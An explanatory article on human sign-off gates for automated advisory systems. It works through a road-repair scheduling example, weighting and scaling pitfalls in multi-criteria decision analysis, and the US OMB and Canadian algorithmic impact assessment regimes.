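# Human authorisation before automated advisory systems act on declared weights and limits

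## What is an authorisation gate, and what does it check?

An authorisation gate is a point that an automated process cannot pass until a person with the authority to refuse has approved. Builders call the same device a hold point. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a guide from an Australian construction firm, defines this as a point beyond which work may not proceed unless a designated person authorises it. At a witness point, that person may inspect the work, but it can continue whether or not they do. Masterspec, which publishes building specifications in New Zealand, advises using hold points only for the critical parts of a job.

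In software, the gate usually controls an advisory system, a program that ranks options or computes a plan and whose output takes effect once someone releases it. Such programs rank patients for a donated organ, plan radiotherapy doses and work out which power stations should run. The word "advisory" can mislead. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, regardless of who formally has the final say. It advises treating a system that staff rely on heavily as if it operated alone.

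People steer an advisory system through its declared parameters, which are the weights, limits and other settings that they state in advance and the system then applies. A weight is a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to the others in a combined score, so a very cheap option can make up for being somewhat less safe. A constraint is a limit that an option must meet whatever its score. If no option meets every constraint, the case is called infeasible, and the sensible output is a hold, which is a recorded state in which nothing goes ahead until a stated condition comes true or a deadline passes.

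### A city picks a repair schedule

An invented city uses software to choose between three schedules for a set of urgent road repairs. The city has given safety a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and low disruption 0.2. Staff score safety and disruption from 0 to 100, where a high disruption score means little disruption. The software calculates the cost score, giving 0 to the most expensive schedule, 100 to the cheapest, and the third a score in proportion to its saving over the most expensive. The cheapest schedule saves £25,000 and Schedule C saves £10,000, so Schedule C gets 40.

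| Schedule | Safety score | Cost | Cost score | Disruption score | Time for urgent repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | £95,000 | 0 | 40 | 6 days | 53 |
| B | 60 | £70,000 | 100 | 70 | 9 days | 74 |
| C | 75 | £85,000 | 40 | 60 | 7 days | 61.5 |

The total is the weighted sum:

$$\text{total} = 0.5 \times \text{safety} + 0.3 \times \text{cost} + 0.2 \times \text{disruption}$$

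For C that gives 37.5 + 12 + 12 = 61.5. B has the highest score, 12.5 points more than C. But the city also requires the schedule to cost no more than £90,000 and to finish the urgent repairs within 7 days. A costs too much and B takes too long, so the software selects C, the only schedule that meets both constraints.

### From declaration to action

People first declare the parameters, justify them in writing and have someone independent review them. A named person then signs, the system runs, and its result leads to action or to a hold.

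The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out a real version of the steps up to the signature in M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI. It applies to "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before putting such a system into service, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and its expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments must go into the assessment and reach the person who accepts the risk and signs. The reviewer has no veto under this wording, but the signer would find it hard to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

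(The city's scheduler would probably fall outside the memorandum, oddly enough, because OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems whose behaviour consists only of rules that humans have defined. EDPS takes the broader view and counts rule-based programs too. For the purposes of a gate the broader view seems right: a weighted sum can send a repair crew to the wrong street as well as a neural network can.)

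In the repair example, declaring means writing down the three weights, the two limits, the cost scale and the name of whoever assigns the safety scores. The cost scale is included because a different scale would change what the 0.3 means. Someone checking this step can confirm that the weights add up to 1 and that the declaration includes everything that could change the result.

The justification gives a reason for each number. Another engineer can check a reason such as "Seven days, because the engineers expect the temporary patches to last about a week", but would find very little to check in "Seven days is our usual target".

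An independent reviewer can vary the numbers to see whether the choice changes, which is more useful than rereading the reasons. If the budget limit rises to £95,000, A qualifies, but C still beats it by 61.5 to 53. If the time limit rises to 9 days instead, B qualifies and wins. The time limit therefore decides this case. The weights have no effect because only C meets the current limits, so it would win under any weights. They will matter next month, when two or three schedules meet the limits. By reporting this, the reviewer lets the signer know that the time limit is the setting to examine in this case.

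The official who signs should have the parameters, the reasons and the reviewer's comments to hand, and should be able to say no. The authorisation should state what the signature covers, because approving schedule C covers only that schedule, while approving the weights and limits covers every schedule the software later selects under them, including ones that nobody has drawn up yet.

Then the software runs. This step checks that the values in the program match those on the signed page. If they do, the work order for C goes out. If the budget had been below £85,000, no schedule would have met both limits, and the software should have issued a hold instead of the least bad work order.

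### Three places for a gate

An institution can put a gate before a system enters service, before a set of parameters takes effect, or before each action. The person authorising has different things to check at each point.

Before the system enters service, reviewers examine how it works. This stage includes OMB's pre-deployment tests and questions about the quality of the data. For the city, a tester could feed in last year's repairs to confirm that the software adds up correctly and rejects schedules that break a limit. The tester can also find out who can change the settings. But next winter's weights do not exist yet, so nobody can approve them at this stage. OMB partly deals with later changes by requiring reassessment after a "significant modification", which it defines as a change to the system or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. It is arguable whether cutting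 the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would count, because the cut rewrites no code but could change which streets get the safer repair.

That is a good reason for a second gate at the parameters. Actual roadworks have one. The *Standard Specification for Roadworks* (2024), from the Department of Infrastructure, Planning and Logistics in Australia's Northern Territory, includes a hold point for portable traffic signals. The contractor must submit a form at least five working days ahead, seeking approval for the signals and their proposed time settings, and may not use them until an authorised officer has signed. The officer approves the timings once, rather than approving each change from red to green. If the contractor amends the traffic management plan, the amended plan needs a new audit or appraisal, and new consent, before anyone uses it. At a parameter gate, then, a person can examine the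 values and the reasons for them, and can test them on sample cases, but does not yet know which cases will actually arise.

Only a gate before each action shows the approver the actual case. An official looking at schedule C might notice that its third day falls on the city marathon, which none of the scores reflect. Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by calling other tools, have made this kind of gate common. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual arrangements. The agent may stop and ask before every consequential action. It may act first and show the result before committing it or moving on. Or it may run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt for a human. Showing the result afterwards works as a gate only for whatever has not yet taken effect.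 An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives the example of an email. Reviewing it after it has been sent may help with detection and accountability, but that is a different control from approving it in advance.

In well-built agent software, the list of actions that need approval is itself a setting. Zhou and colleagues describe such permissions as explicit rules, kept apart from the program's logic so that people can version and audit them, with organisation-wide rules that no single project can override. Anyone who can edit the list can remove the gate, so changes to the list should also pass through a parameter gate.

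EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. That is surely correct for an unusual case, such as the marathon on day three, but less convincing for a badly chosen weight. A bad weight skews every schedule slightly, and an official who sees the schedules one at a time may never notice, whereas a reviewer at the parameter gate sees the weight itself. Asking a human first is also not practicable for some actions, such as OMB's example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. The agency must still work out suitable oversight for that mechanism, and in practice much of it has to happen earlier, when people approve the mechanism and its settings.

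### A control on paper and a control that works

Suppose the city's policy reads, "No repair schedule may be issued until the head of highways has approved the weights and limits." This sentence alone does not give the city an authorisation gate. The Mondaq article separates three things that people tend to call "control". The stated control is what a policy or contract requires, the operating control is the mechanism that makes it happen, and the evidence of operation is the record that it happened.

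In the city, the operating control might be a software lock that refuses to issue a work order unless the loaded parameters match the signed version. The evidence might be a log showing which version ran, who signed it and when. Without the lock, an engineer could change the time limit from 7 days to 9, and the software would pick B and issue the work order. The policy would still be in force and a genuine signature would still be on file, but the signature would be for parameters the software no longer uses. Anyone who checked only that a signature exists would miss the change.

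Auditors have long drawn a similar distinction. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, has them first test whether a control's design would prevent or detect the errors that matter if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. They then test whether it does operate that way, and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, from the US Congress's audit office, puts a stage in between, where somebody has to put the control into operation. GAO gives the example of an agency that has a policy on cost estimates but never tells the offices that are supposed to follow it. GAO adds that a control cannot operate effectively if it was poorly designed. For example, if a rule requires the head of highways to sign the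 weights but doesn't mention the limits, any change to the limits would still get through, even if the rule were followed perfectly.

EDPS describes a case in which the power to refuse was mostly formal. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and in some offices local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

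An institution's statements can also be unsupported by its own records. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's practices to their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. NASA's updated inventory listed the independent review of that use as not completed and its monitoring protocols as still in progress.

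Some other uses left the process because agencies reclassified them. The Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two office assistants, which exempted them from the requirements. These may well be fair judgements (a records system is not obviously a danger to anyone's rights), but they show how much depends on what the Mondaq article calls the trigger, the event that sets a control going. The trigger is the first of eight elements that the article recommends an organisation trace for any control, followed by actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. For the city, the trigger should be any change to any declared parameter. The software should detect the change itself, because a gate that relies on the engineer to report changes would let Friday's edit through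 if the engineer forgot to mention it.

How much a record proves depends on how the checker obtained it. The PCAOB ranks the usual tests from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Concluding that a control works also takes more evidence than concluding that it is failing, though the PCAOB does not require a control to run without a single deviation. In the city, an auditor could interview the head of highways, watch an approval take place, compare the signed page with the log, and recompute the totals to see whether the result is C. But recomputing the totals tests the arithmetic, which was not the main worry. To test the gate, the auditor should take a copy of the system, change the time limit to 9 days without a signature, and see whether it issues a work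 order for B.

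## Why must the weights be declared before the system runs?

An auditor can use that test to check whether the software uses the signed numbers, but not whether 0.5 was a sensible weight for safety. The city can measure how long temporary patches last and collect better quotes, but no measurement shows how much extra money a safer schedule is worth. Somebody has to judge that, and others may reasonably disagree, especially when a system ranks patients, as the US lung allocation score does.

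If the city declares the weights before the software runs, a safety engineer or a councillor can dispute them before anyone knows which schedule they favour. Declaring them early also makes it harder for an official to choose a schedule first and then look for weights that support it.

### A weight is a price

The city's totals come from what decision analysts call the additive model:

$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(a)$$

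Here $v_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on criterion $i$, usually from 0 to 100, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. In *CritLens*, which describes a tool for comparing products from their reviews, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the model keeps the evidence (the scores) apart from the preferences (the weights), so a user can change the weights without scoring anything again. In practice the two overlap a little, because a safety score of 75 already contains somebody's opinion. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun et al. (2025, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*) found that the starting value an analyst offers can change how people score a criterion, and therefore the totals.

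Because the model adds the scores up, the weights fix how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. In the city, £25,000 separates a cost score of 0 from a cost score of 100, so each £250 saved adds one cost point, or 0.3 points in the total. A safety point adds 0.5 to the total, so it is worth £250 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about £417. Schedule B is 30 safety points worse than A, which comes to £12,500 at this rate, but it is £25,000 cheaper, so it would win even if the two were equally disruptive.

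Giving half the weight to safety sounds cautious. Stating the same policy as £417 per safety point gives an engineer a specific figure to dispute.

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives an everyday example. A tenant values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the cut is worth 10 points on the rent scale and the 10 miles are worth 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the distance scale ran only from 5 to 15 miles, the same 10 miles would be worth 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences had not changed.

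### The same weights on a different scale

This example ignores the city's budget and time limits so that all three schedules are eligible. The city scores cost from £95,000 (0 points) to £70,000 (100 points). If an engineer instead scores it from £200,000 (0 points) to £0 (100 points), A gets 52.5 for cost, B gets 65 and C gets 57.5. The table gives the totals on both scales, as well as the totals on the city's scale with the weights changed to 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for cost and disruption.

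| Schedule | City's weights, city's cost scale | City's weights, £0 to £200,000 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, city's cost scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 68.75 | 76 |
| B | 74 | 63.5 | 65 |
| C | 61.5 | 66.75 | 70 |

The order reverses on the wider scale, although the weights are unchanged. A cost point is now £2,000 instead of £250, so a safety point is worth about £3,333, eight times as much as before. To keep it at £417, the city would have to declare weights of 0.161 for safety, 0.774 for cost and 0.065 for disruption. Anyone comparing these weights with the originals would think the city cared much less about safety, when it had only changed the cost scale.

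So an official who wants schedule A can get it by raising the safety weight to 0.8 or by widening the cost scale. Raising the weight is visible, and someone will probably ask why. Widening the scale doesn't change the published weights, and a scale from £0 to £200,000 looks neutral. A declaration that lists the weights but not the ends of each scale would not reveal this change.

It can also happen without anyone intending it. The city's rule sets the ends of the cost scale from the schedules being compared. If a contractor adds a fourth schedule at £200,000, the scale stretches to include it, and the totals become 77.2 for A, 76.0 for C and 74 for B. The new schedule has no chance of winning, but it reverses the order of the other three. An auditor who compared the running parameters with the signed page would find no difference. The scale can also shrink. If next month's schedules all cost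 between £80,000 and £81,000, that £1,000 will count for as much as 60 safety points.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) calls this kind of scale local and recommends global scales, whose ends the decision-maker fixes from experience rather than from the options at hand. Global scales seem clearly better for a system that runs repeatedly, because the rate of exchange stays the same from one run to the next. But the choice of ends can still change the ranking, so the city has to settle the weights and the scales together. A scale from £60,000 to £110,000 is at least as easy to defend as one from £0 to £200,000, and with the city's weights it puts B first again (68, against 64.5 for C and 62 for A).

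### How people arrive at the numbers

In swing weighting, people compare improvements rather than criteria in the abstract. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats swing weighting as the critical element of the analysis because it accounts for how far apart the best and worst options are on each criterion.

For the city, a facilitator would ask the head of highways to imagine a schedule at the bottom of every scale, with a safety score of 0, a disruption score of 0 and a cost of £95,000, and to choose which of the three she would move to the top of its scale first. If she picks safety, that move gets 100 points and she rates the other two moves against it. Ratings of 100, 60 and 40, divided by their sum, give the city's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those weights make a £25,000 saving worth 60% of the move from the worst safety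 score to the best. Few heads of highways would agree to that if asked directly.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) has people compare criteria two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. If safety is twice as important as cost, and cost twice as important as disruption, safety ought to be four times as important as disruption. A consistency ratio (CR) measures how far the answers depart from this pattern:

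$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, and $RI$ is the average value of the numerator for tables filled in at random. Perfectly coherent answers give a ratio of 0, and analysts usually accept anything below 0.1. If the official gave the other two answers and then said that safety and disruption were equally important, the ratio would be roughly 0.2 and she would have to reconsider her answers. When Wu and colleagues had AI language models fill in such tables, only 57.3% passed.

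Passing the check shows that the answers are coherent, but not that they are right. Someone who reversed every answer, making disruption four times as important as safety, would get the same ratio.

*WST Multi-Object Spectrograph Fiber Positioners* (Pernecker, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project used pairwise comparison when choosing between four designs for the 32,000 small robots that are to position optical fibres in a planned telescope. The project agreed the criteria, then set the weights, and only then graded the designs. The weights were 0.318 for transmission efficiency, 0.304 for reliability and maintenance, 0.285 for operational efficiency, and 0.094 for technical risk and cost. Reviewers graded each design from −2 to +2 against a standard design. A "bending spine" design came first with 0.58 and a "tilting spine" second with 0.30.

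The order matters here because the institutes building the designs belong to the project whose members grade them. Now that the grades are published, anyone can calculate that the tilting spine would win if technical risk and cost had a third of the weight and the other weights shrank in proportion. Its supporters could propose that change in good faith, but nobody could easily tell whether they had. Pernecker and colleagues plan to refine the criteria, weights and grades before a second study. New test results are a good reason to change a grade, but a much weaker reason to change a weight.

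(The weights may have another problem. In AHP the number from 1 to 9 normally records how much more important one criterion is, but Pernecker and colleagues describe it as a confidence scale. A reviewer who was certain of a small difference might therefore have entered 9, which the method would read as nine times as important.)

Setting the weights first only partly protects a one-off choice like this, because the reviewers already knew the four designs and could guess which weights would favour each one. The city is better protected because the weights it signs in spring will apply to winter schedules that nobody has drawn up yet.

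The list of criteria needs declaring as well, because splitting a criterion in two can increase its total weight. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* examines people's tendency to give different criteria the same weight. Someone who weighted safety, cost and disruption equally would give cost a third of the total. If an official split cost into labour and materials, the same tendency would give cost half. Researchers call this effect splitting bias, and *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists experiments on it going back to 1988, including one that tested whether instruction could reduce it.

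### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

If the range of options on one criterion doubles, and its 0 to 100 scale is stretched to cover the new range, its weight should double relative to the others. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people do this. They asked students to weight six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a liquefied natural gas plant, with written instructions to take the ranges into account. They then changed the range of one criterion in each problem, such as the number of break-ins a year, and asked the students to set the weights again. The 20 students produced 40 new weightings, of which one was correct and fewer than half moved in the right direction.

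A second experiment gave the students a very simple task. They saw three cars and learned that the experimenter assigned two-thirds of the weight to fuel economy and one-third to the car's heaviness. They then learned that an invention had doubled every car's mileage, which also doubled the range of mileages. The right answer is to raise the weight on fuel economy to four-fifths. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. Another 35 had to state a new ratio, and 14 moved it the wrong way, though the researchers suspect that their wording confused this group.

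Later researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, and Monat gives their average as 0.34. Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 when people simply rated importance, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that AHP weights, which come from pairwise comparisons, were significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights.

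The weights people give in answer to trade-off questions can depend on which criterion is used as the yardstick. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each person answered some questions that used their most important criterion as the yardstick and some that used their least important. The middle criterion got an average weight of 0.272 with the first yardstick and 0.331 with the second. When they ranked simulated apartments with each set of weights, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means complete agreement. They recommend using both yardsticks together, which gave weights in between. That is sensible, but combining two sets of answers was almost bound to do that, and nobody knows what the people's true weights were.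 A facilitator can evidently move a weight by several hundredths without meaning to, through the choice of question, so the declaration should record the method too.

In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat grants that poor adjustment often makes no difference, but he constructs a case where it does. Three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. On a local scale, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive is better on everything except price. Full adjustment would cut the price weight to 0.179. At 0.507, Monat's figure for someone who adjusts about as well as Fischer's swing-weighting subjects, the cheapest car would still win narrowly. A person buying one car would surely notice the problem. A system that runs every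 week will sooner or later run when the quotes are nearly equal, and nobody may be checking the result.

### Eleven stakeholders and one energy plan

Even careful weighting does not settle whose weights to use. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, studied how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with decarbonised energy in 2045. They used swing weighting to obtain weights on 11 objectives from 11 stakeholders, including managers, staff, students, energy experts and a climate initiative. They then ranked 691 possible energy systems by each stakeholder's preferences.

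Most stakeholders put economic performance first and the quality of life on campus last, but they differed widely on cost, the environment and security of supply. One gave energy diversity a weight of zero, reasoning that more kinds of equipment would need more staff. Another declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying it was hard to generalise from the measures offered. Someone could easily enter that refusal in a spreadsheet as a zero, which would mean something quite different. None of the 691 systems was in every stakeholder's top 10%, and the cheapest was in the top 10% for only three stakeholders. The disagreement did not follow institutional lines, so giving each department one vote would not have captured it.

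This is a serious objection to any single set of declared weights. Averaging the 11 sets would have produced one ranking, but possibly one that no stakeholder would have signed. Still, without the separate weights, nobody would have known where the stakeholders disagreed. In every stakeholder's top 10%, a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre ran at full capacity. The university could presumably go ahead with those and keep arguing about heat pumps and biomass. Where there is no such overlap, someone with authority has to choose, and the declaration should name that person and state whose weights they chose.

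### How exact do the weights need to be?

Critics also object that weighted scoring gives false precision, and a weight of 0.318 for transmission efficiency is open to that objection. As quoted in Designing Buildings' *Multi criteria decision analysis*, the 2020 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, permitted swing weighting under an experienced facilitator but ruled out simple weighting and scoring as a valid objective method. Announcing a later edition, the UK government said that ministers would see a more rounded assessment instead of being guided by one headline number. The statement concerned benefit-cost ratios, but the same worry applies to a weighted total.

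Software cannot calculate with "safety matters a lot", so the program will contain an exact weight whether or not anyone declares it. Critics are right that nobody can measure a weight to three decimal places, but a weight of 0.5 is exact because someone chose it, as with a speed limit.

A reviewer can use sensitivity analysis to find out how far the safety weight could move before the decision changed. With the city's own cost scale, and with cost and disruption kept in their ratio of 3 to 2, schedule B has the highest total at every safety weight up to about 0.70, and schedule A has the highest total above that. Two engineers who disagree over whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.6 would therefore still choose the same schedule from these three, but two who disagree over 0.65 or 0.75 would not.

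The city could also declare a range instead of a single weight, since people who cannot agree on a number can often agree on a range. *A multi-criteria decision support system to evaluate the effectiveness of training courses* (2024) uses a method in which the decision-maker supplies only rough lower and upper limits for each weight. If the city declared 0.4 to 0.6 for safety, B would win throughout and the software could go ahead. If it declared 0.6 to 0.8, the winner would depend on the exact weight, and the software should stop and ask a person. The limits are judgements too, so the training-course study also tested how its scores and rankings changed when the limits moved.

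### Limits that no score can outweigh

None of this will satisfy someone who thinks that certain things should not be traded for others. In the additive model, enough of one good can make up for a shortage of almost any other. Under the city's weights, a schedule that matched B on cost and disruption but scored only 20 on safety would total 54 and beat A, which scores 90 on safety.

The stakeholders in Bochum largely rejected this kind of compensation when the interviewers showed them what it implied. Bergup and colleagues therefore used a different formula, with scores between 0 and 1:

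$$V(a) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(a)^{\gamma} \right)^{1/\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula is the additive model. As $\gamma$ falls towards 0, a very low score on one criterion lowers the total more, and good scores on the others compensate for it less. They set $\gamma$ at 0.2. In the city, that would cut A's total from 53 to about 12 out of 100, because A scores 0 for cost. B and C would each lose less than 2 points. When $\gamma$ reaches 0, the formula multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight, so any score of 0 makes the total 0. That amounts to a veto, which would be absurd on the city's local scale because the most expensive schedule always scores 0 for cost, even if it costs only £10 more than the others.

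A constraint is a plainer way to impose a veto. The city could rule out any schedule with a safety score below 50, however much it saves. That rule is easy to understand, and no change to the weights can get around it. Some optimisation programs replace such limits with large penalties in the score, so large enough gains elsewhere can again outweigh what people meant to protect.

Vetoes are also value judgements, and they do not always protect what one would expect. The £90,000 limit protects the budget, and it rules out A, the safest of the three schedules, for being £5,000 over, however high its safety score. The limits also led to C being selected, even though C does not have the highest total at any safety weight as long as the weights for cost and disruption stay in a ratio of 3 to 2.

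## Why must the choice be justified in writing?

The city's seven-day limit rules out schedule B, which is £15,000 cheaper than C. A councillor who wants to save that money, or a resident whose street comes last in schedule C, can challenge the limit only if somebody has written down the reason for it.

Courts have made officials give reasons on much the same grounds. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the government had ordered Mavis Baker to leave Canada, although four of her children were born there. She had asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and the letter refusing her gave no reasons. Her lawyer then obtained an immigration officer's notes on the case, without which she would have had very little to appeal against. The Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness required written reasons when so much was at stake, and it accepted the notes as those reasons. It also found that the notes would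 make a reasonable observer suspect bias, and it sent the case back for a different officer to decide.

The Court repeated the argument that officials think more carefully when they have to write down their reasons. It also mentioned the worry that this duty takes time and may make officials less candid. Expecting a judge to read her notes may lead an officer to write better notes or only more guarded ones.

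Written reasons also help people who arrive later. Suppose the city based its seven-day limit on how long its patches lasted, and then switches to a material that lasts a month. If the record gives that reason, next year's auditor can see that it no longer applies. The limit may well stay at seven days for years if the record gives only the number, because nobody will be sure that it is safe to change.

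### What the record should contain

For the city, an adequate record could fit on a page or two.

| Item | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing between schedules for urgent repairs, not for planned resurfacing |
| Parameters and their sources | Seven days: the engineers' estimate of how long patches last. £90,000: what remains in the repairs budget. Weights: the head of highways, by swing weighting |
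| Alternatives rejected | A limit of nine days, which would select B and save £15,000 but leave patches in place longer than the engineers expect them to last |
| Tests | A rerun of last winter's repairs, and the safety weight at which the choice changes |
| Known limits | The scores take no account of public events or frost |
| People affected | Residents and bus passengers on the streets that the contractor repairs last |
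| Renewal | 1 October, or as soon as the patching material changes |

The rejected alternative may be the most useful entry, because it shows the person signing what they would give up by accepting the limit. Known limitations are easier to leave out. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on AI documentation in which people completed the sections on limitations and evaluation least often. This is unsurprising because the person filling in the form usually wants the system approved.

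### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada requires a record of this kind for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and was amended on 24 June 2025, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting such a system into use.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. The answers carry points. The risk answers can add up to 169, of which 55 are for data, 52 for impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation answers can add up to 77. If $R$ is the risk score and $M$ the mitigation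 score, then:

$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The current score, as a percentage of 169, gives a level from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact).

This is another additive model with declared weights, and it has the usual weaknesses. A system with full marks for impact and decision type but none elsewhere would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only level II. A real system like that would also score some points for its data and algorithm, but it would need at least 69 on top of the 60 to reach level IV. The mitigation rule also means that a single point can change a project's level. A project with 95 risk points and 61 mitigation points scores 56%, which is level III, but one more mitigation point lowers its score to 48%, which is level II.

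Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This seems the wrong way round, because a department that has never looked into how its system affects disabled people would get a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem.

The level determines what the department has to do next. The table takes its peer-review rules from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Its rules on human involvement and approval come from two texts that preceded the June 2025 amendments: the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

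| Level | Score | Peer review | Human involvement (2023 and draft) | Approval to operate (2023) | Approval to operate (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide without direct human involvement | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | As level I | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department | Deputy head of the department |
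| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, with independent reports | As level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Treasury Board |

The draft would have required a named official to approve every system, including those at the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability at senior level among the main improvements in the adopted amendments, along with more transparency and better testing and monitoring. The draft also proposed that, from level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service should be told the main factors behind the output, such as the weights of certain factors, and how officers used the output. That would give the person affected some of the same information as the auditor.

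Every department has to publish its assessment, whatever the level. It completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers fit the system it built. It publishes the second version.

A department answers the questions about its own system, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* lists Canada's process among the governance tools that rely on self-assessment. From level II upwards, a peer reviewer first checks the answers against the available evidence to confirm the level. If a discrepancy calls for a new assessment, the reviewer should not continue until the department has dealt with it. The government advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work. The reviewer's report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister before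 launch, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary.

A level I system gets no such check. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used to manage employment insurance work show 30 risk points and level I, so the directive did not require a peer review or public notice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points in spring 2024. On that scale, the model scored 24%, and three more points would have put it at level II and required review by an outside expert. Answers most need checking when a system scores just below a threshold, but at this threshold no outside check is required.

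### A visa assessment, followed through

Canada's immigration department uses a system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the system's published assessment and peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

According to the assessment, the system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically decides that some applicants are eligible. Officers make all refusals and the final decision on each application, and they do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. The department's answers put the system at level II.

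Level II means moderate impact overall, but the department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It gave three reasons: the system only sorts, it automates only favourable findings, and it follows the legislation. These are proper reasons because someone can disagree with them. An applicant, for example, might argue that being sorted into a slow queue is also an effect. To judge that objection, a reader would need to know how much longer complex cases wait than they did before, but the assessment contains little about how sorting affects processing or which facts make an application complex.

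On Reddit, applicants compared waiting times and wrote about job offers, weddings and a baby due in November. One reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. The posts show that the missing figure was the one applicants cared about, but they don't show that the sorting system delayed anybody. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were in the groups about visitor visas, and people who are still waiting have more reason to post.

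In its peer review, the National Research Council, a federal research body, found that the model was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow, and praised its transparency. It also recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. The public can read what the reviewer suggested and why the department rejected it because the department had to respond to the review.

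The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months and recommended monitoring its settings. Retraining may change which applications count as complex, so the published reasons cover the method better than they cover the current quarter's tree. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this to require an assessment after every quarterly retraining, but four small changes in the same direction could together be significant.

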